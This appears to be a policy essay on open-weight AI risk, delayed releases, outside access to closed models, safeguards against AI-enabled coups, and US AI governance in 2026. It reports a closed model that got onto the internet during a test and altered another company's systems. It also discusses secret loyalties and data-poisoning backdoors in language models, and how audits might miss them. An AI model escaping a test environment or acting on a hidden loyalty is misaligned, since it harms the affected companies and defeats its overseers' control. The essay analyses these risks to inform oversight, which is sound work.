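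Few developers have measured marginal risk well. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI gave extra weight to how much harm they would add, because it could do little after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI compared them with closed models and three Chinese open ones. More than a year later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still made no systematic comparison of this kind. It adds that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough, because people may later retrain a model to remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how much risk open models add over closed ones.

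A developer that underestimates the risk of releasing a model's weights will not be able to recall them. ARTEX's author had the same problem with the program's code, which he or she withdrew in October because people were misusing it. Copies kept circulating, and somebody was selling a commercial edition.

Defenders can use the same models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the intrusion into its systems. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect AI hacking tools to favour attackers at first and perhaps later give more people access to good defence. The Greek organisation could have closed one route into its mail server without AI by changing its keys.

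### Market, political and military power

Open weights reduce market concentration among companies that serve models or build products on them. They also limit what OpenAI can charge when an open model is good enough for the job. But some of the money a closed developer would have earned goes to cloud companies and chipmakers, which are also few in number. Publishing weights does little to change who can afford to train a frontier model, except perhaps by reducing the leaders' profits. Overall, open weights benefit a country that mostly buys AI. The benefit is less certain for the United States, which sells the chips and cloud services but also sells the closed models.

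The effect on political power is more mixed. A developer can't punish critics by cutting off their access to a published model, and people who dislike the model's political defaults can change them. But open weights don't reduce the money that AI investors spend on elections, and they give citizens little protection from a government that can retrain the same weights for surveillance and has far more computers. Open weights thus take power from developers, but within a country much of that power may go to the state. They are more useful against exclusive access, because a president or chief executive who kept the best model to himself would face opponents whose models were months behind instead of years.

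Almost all the evidence on military power concerns hacking. Open weights spread hacking ability to weaker states and small groups, including ones that a closed developer would have refused to serve. They do much less to help anyone fight a conventional war. The United States keeps its advantage in computing power, which would help it in a long contest with China. But that advantage doesn't stop a small team from spending a few hundred dollars on tokens to break into a ministry that hasn't changed its keys.

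## Arrangements between fully closed and fully open

A developer has options between keeping a model's weights private forever and publishing them at launch. It can publish them later, or keep the model closed but give chosen outsiders access. Governments could also merge the leading developers into one project, or keep them separate so that they can check each other. It helps to compare these arrangements by who can use, inspect, or stop the model, and who can prevent one party from taking sole control.

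| Arrangement | Use | Inspect | Stop | Prevent sole control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed open weights | Customers at first, then anyone with enough compute | Testers at first, then anyone | The developer, until it publishes | Anyone running the published model, though it is older than the developer's best |
| Shared access to a closed model | Customers, and outsiders whom the developer or the law selects | Auditors and researchers, as far as their access allows | The developer, or a government with legal power | Legislators, courts and staff, if they have access of their own |
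| Several competing closed models | Customers of each developer | Each developer and its auditors | Each developer, for its own model | The other developers |
| One allied project | Participating governments and licensed companies | The partners | Mainly the leading government | Allies, legislators and courts, if they can make the project obey |

### Publishing the weights later

The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* describes a plan, which it attributes to Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, to trade antitrust protection for scheduled, independently tested open releases. This would make delayed release routine. A developer could decline the protection, but one that claimed it would have to publish.

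Developers want the protection because American law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and nobody is sure which safety agreements count. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies took comments on new guidelines until May 2026 but had not issued any. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, they tested only models they had already released, and Lawfare suggests that the companies may have feared regulators' scrutiny. Two companies that can't compare unreleased models may each miss a danger that the other has found.

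Gupta, Fuller and Speer admit that only a narrow range of models would suit the trade. Just timing a release so that it is both safe and competitive is difficult. If defenders need a head start of T months, and the best Chinese open model is L months behind the closed frontier, then an American developer that publishes after d months meets both aims only if

T ≤ d < L

Suppose defenders need two months and the Chinese model is four months behind. Delaying the American model's release by three months then works. But if small hospitals need six months to install fixes, no delay works, because the American model would come out either before the hospitals are ready or after a better Chinese model is available.

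A delay longer than L is fairly safe because criminals can already download a better model, but for the same reason the delayed model is unlikely to win customers. A developer could avoid some of this conflict between safety and sales by removing hacking skills and publishing the rest of the model early, as Tencent and Moonshot did.

A developer that agreed to publish its weights after a delay, in exchange for antitrust protection, would still lose money. OpenAI planned to sell GPT-5 through its API for about sixteen months. If it had published the weights after three months, it would have faced competing hosts for the other thirteen. Developers would decline the exchange unless the antitrust protection was worth more than the lost sales.

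### When a model fails its test, or is too weak

A developer whose model fails its risk test could remove the dangerous ability and try again, publish a weaker model, or publish nothing. Its choice would depend on what happens to its antitrust protection. If it keeps the protection, it gains from failing, because it can cooperate with competitors without publishing its weights. If it loses the protection at once, it has a strong reason to press the testers for a pass, and competitors would have to stop sharing warnings with it just when it has an unusually dangerous model.

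A better rule would let the developer keep its protection for a limited time while it fixes the model, and require it to publish its strongest older model that passes. The testers would also have to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as a criminal might.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute points out that the center's staffing limits how strong such a requirement can be.

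Releasing a closed model after testers miss their deadline may be tolerable, because the developer can withdraw it if they find a danger a week later. Open weights should not be released if the deadline is missed. But if the center is slow, American open models will arrive late and lose to Chinese ones, so the trade would need well-funded testers. The institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

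Meta's experience shows why a developer might offer closed access to a model before publishing its weights. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because a testing company had misconfigured the system, and then altered another company's internal systems. Meta began selling access on 9 July and disclosed the breach on 5 August, according to Tech Policy Press. If it had published the weights on 9 July, people could have run copies for nearly four weeks before learning of the breach.

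The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that the government's voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Central's *Cui Bono* notes that his proposals also suited Anthropic commercially. That is a reason to look closely at who would write the tests, but not to exempt open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

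A model can also pass its test but be too weak to compete. Most start-ups would ignore such a model, but some buyers might accept it if it were more secure. In 2025 CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American models, and that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model. A water company might reasonably accept a less capable American model for that reason, though a company that translates film subtitles probably wouldn't.

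Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that a government could require the leading developer to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more chips. At recent rates of progress, a tenth of the leader's effective compute corresponds roughly to its best model from a year earlier. Rivals are much closer than that today, so the rule would barely reduce the leader's advantage now, but it would matter if one developer automated its research and pulled far ahead. Selling weights to a few developers also gives criminals less access than publishing them would, unless a buyer leaks them.

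### Letting outsiders into a closed model

A developer can widen access gradually without deciding in advance where to stop. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has proposed moving a model from a monitored API towards full open weights, with each step depending on evidence from the last. At the API stage, the developer would learn how ordinary users misuse the model, but much less about what someone could do after retraining the weights, which is the main danger of the final step.

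Defenders mostly need to use a model early. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical infrastructure and shared what they learned. This gave them a head start over criminals, but also over competitors outside the project. AI Central cites an argument in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, that the arrangement could break antitrust law. Published criteria for joining and a fixed end date would make the arrangement less unfair with little loss of security.

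Researchers need to look inside a model as well as use it. NTIA advised in 2024 that the government should help independent researchers, along with its own testers, get access to some closed models. *Position* (2025), a paper on research access, proposes the cheaper method of requiring each frontier developer to publish a small "analog" of its large model. It reports that safety methods developed on small models generalise well to large ones. But a small model can't reveal everything about the large one, such as a secret loyalty that an executive might have trained into only the large model.

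Legislators and judges need enough access to AI models to act as a check on the president. The executive order of June 2026 gave early access only to the executive branch. Congress could require the same access for its own technical staff, who would work for both parties. The staff could then test an official's claim that a model was too dangerous to release, or notice that it was good at planning a purge of the civil service. They would find it harder to learn whether the developer had given the president a better model than theirs.

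Buying from several suppliers protects a government if one of them refuses to supply it. It also keeps one developer with a hidden aim from controlling everything, which is why Forethought recommends it for military AI. But if three suppliers all use the same company's AI to design their systems, that company could compromise all three.

Even truly independent suppliers might not prevent a coup. If three suppliers each provide a third of an army's robots, one compromised supplier would give a plotter more than three times the 10 percent that Davidson thinks could be enough for a coup. Having several suppliers protects a country only if the people who control the other two-thirds of the robots can and will use them to defend the constitution.

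### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought proposes safeguarding against AI-enabled coups with rules for using AI, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of powerful abilities. These safeguards need to be in place before AI can seriously help a small group seize power, because by then the people who benefit from weak rules may be able to block stronger ones.

The rules would go into contracts with governments and into model specs, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. A model would have to obey the law and refuse to help anyone get around the developer's security or plant a secret loyalty in a model. Governments would not use AI for partisan purposes, and no one person would command enough military AI to carry out a coup. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. It also wants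 each one to have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

A plotter can do a lot without breaking the law or asking obviously suspicious questions. He might ask a model on Monday which officials can call out troops, on Wednesday how courts have treated emergency decrees, and on Friday for a speech about restoring order. A historian might ask for the same things. Reviewers who read all three requests together might notice a pattern, so Forethought recommends keeping and reviewing records. But this only works if the plotter can't delete the records or choose the reviewers, and it gives the reviewers a lot of information about innocent people.

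Forethought hopes that contracts will last because governments can't change them on their own. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is discouraging, since the Pentagon quickly turned to OpenAI. Contract rules would be much stronger if every major supplier included them, or if Congress put them into law.

An audit for secret loyalties looks for hidden aims that don't show up in ordinary tests. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. That is a lot to search, since a frontier model trains on many millions of documents. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a hidden backdoor in a language model.

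Using several auditors helps only if they work differently. If each has a 50 percent chance of finding a loyalty and they work independently, the chance that at least one of three finds it is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent

If all three use the same method, and the loyalty is designed to defeat it, the chance may be close to zero. Auditors who rely on the developer's own AI to read the code have a similar problem, since that AI might share the loyalty.

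The developer can also take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Keeping copies of the fingerprint in several places would let auditors detect later tampering. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty that was already in the weights when the developer took it.

Sharing powerful abilities is meant to prevent exclusive access, but the right people to share with depend on the ability:

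| Ability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Political and other strategy | Usually the public; otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, and others later |
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

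A monopoly would be most dangerous for weapons, but wide access to them would be dangerous too, so sharing is weakest there. Overseers would depend on the developer and the military to tell them what exists. Sharing also can't prove that nobody has withheld a better system. A company could give auditors its second-best research system and use the best one to hide what it was doing.

A determined president or chief executive might remove any of these safeguards. Forethought answers that many people who would never plan a coup might still take an easy opportunity. An executive who has to dismiss the auditors, change the access rules and explain both to the board gives other people several chances to ask what he is doing. This seems right as long as the company needs those people.

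### One project or several

Several safeguards depend on no single developer controlling everything, yet some people who worry about AI want to combine the leading developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the main Western AI companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and the United States stayed in charge. He notes that the programme was also notorious for running late and over budget.

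The partners would start with a pilot project and expand it if it worked. Users in member countries would get access through a central API, or each country would license companies to hold the weights and sell access. If the partnership did well, chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively for a time, so private developers would have to either join the partnership or build smaller models.

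Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. He offers these rankings only as a contribution to the debate. They compare kinds of project, so they don't show that one allied project would be better than four companies competing under good regulation.

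Belfield concedes that his plan would be "an additional concentration", reducing perhaps four projects to one. He argues that rising costs are concentrating AI anyway, and that allies could object or leave. But he expects the American government to make the main decisions and to house and guard the computers. If Canada left in protest, it would lose access and the project would continue. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have more influence because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, but even they could stop only the next set of computers.

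Forethought considered the effects of a single Western project to build AGI, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It thought the effects were very uncertain, but guessed that a single project would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power.

If Western AI companies merged, they would no longer race each other, and a longer lead over China could leave time for safety work. But China might respond by combining its own developers and speeding up. Regulators could slow reckless companies without merging them, and competition sometimes pushes companies to publish safety research or expose each other's mistakes.

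A single project would have fewer points of entry to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a much more valuable target, so spies might attack it sooner and harder. The government could instead help several developers protect their weights, as President Trump's June memorandum directs.

A single project would have no competitor able to expose misconduct and less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also be closer to the president, who can follow one project more easily than five.

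Having several rival projects increases some dangers and reduces others. If each of four projects independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one such accident is about 19 percent, because a careful company can't undo another's accident.

Now suppose that each project's leaders have a 5 percent chance of trying to seize power. An attempt is again more likely with four projects, but the other three can resist it. If they stop 90 percent of attempts, the chance that any attempt succeeds is about 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project that nobody can resist. In this example, rivals have to stop about three-quarters of attempts for four projects to be safer than one.

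That is a lot to expect of companies without soldiers, particularly if the person seizing power is a president who can give orders to all of them. So someone who fears accidents much more than coups could reasonably prefer a single project. I still find the case for several projects stronger, because governments can reduce racing and theft without a merger. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A merger would also be very hard to reverse.

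Forethought suggests a central project that would train and test the base model, then leave several companies to adapt and sell a version nearly as capable as its best. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That body would need protection from political pressure, because a president who controlled it could decide which companies advance.

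### What had been adopted by late 2026

| Measure | Status | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Operating, but voluntary and without open-weight models | None of its own, though officials may use other laws |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged them | Only what the company grants |
| White House accord | Six companies have signed, but nobody can enforce it in court | The company's own managers and board |
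| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Mainly a reporting law |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | Would create an emergency shutdown power |

Of these arrangements, only government testing has already given outsiders regular access to unreleased models. AI Central counts more than 40 evaluations by CAISI and its predecessor, many of them done before the models were released.

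In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an organisation such as METR would get ongoing access to internal systems, training and safety practices, much as an employee does. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

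Evaluators embedded in an AI company could find things that a pre-release test would miss, such as an executive using an unreleased model without the usual limits. They would be much more useful if they could report their findings to Congress or the public without the company's permission. Otherwise, a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave.

Amodei also wants companies to coordinate the pace of development. This goes further than sharing warnings, and Holland & Knight thinks courts could treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal restriction on output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Congress could allow such agreements, but it would have to make sure companies used them to gain time for safety and not to keep prices high.

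The White House accord of 29 September is a page long. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. An independent board committee at each company is supposed to make sure that problems found by the company's auditors get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or method of testing. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

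In the accord, the companies promised to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That is a sensible standard for accidents but not for secret loyalties, because a model that secretly served its company's chief executive would be behaving as he intended.

The accord leaves room for these promises to become law. Trump has also created a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the overall approach as light regulation.

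California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have more force than the accord because they are laws. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, their shared approach includes published safety plans, reports on models and their internal use, and incident reports. These requirements help outsiders find out about problems, but they do less to stop a developer that honestly describes a weak safety plan.

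The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would apply a similar approach nationally and add the emergency shutdown power. Mowshowitz had not yet studied the full text, but he noticed that it lacked a requirement to keep catastrophic risk below any set level. The bill would also permanently override state laws and give enforcement to one under secretary in the Commerce Department. If that official chose not to act against a developer close to the president, New York and California could no longer step in.
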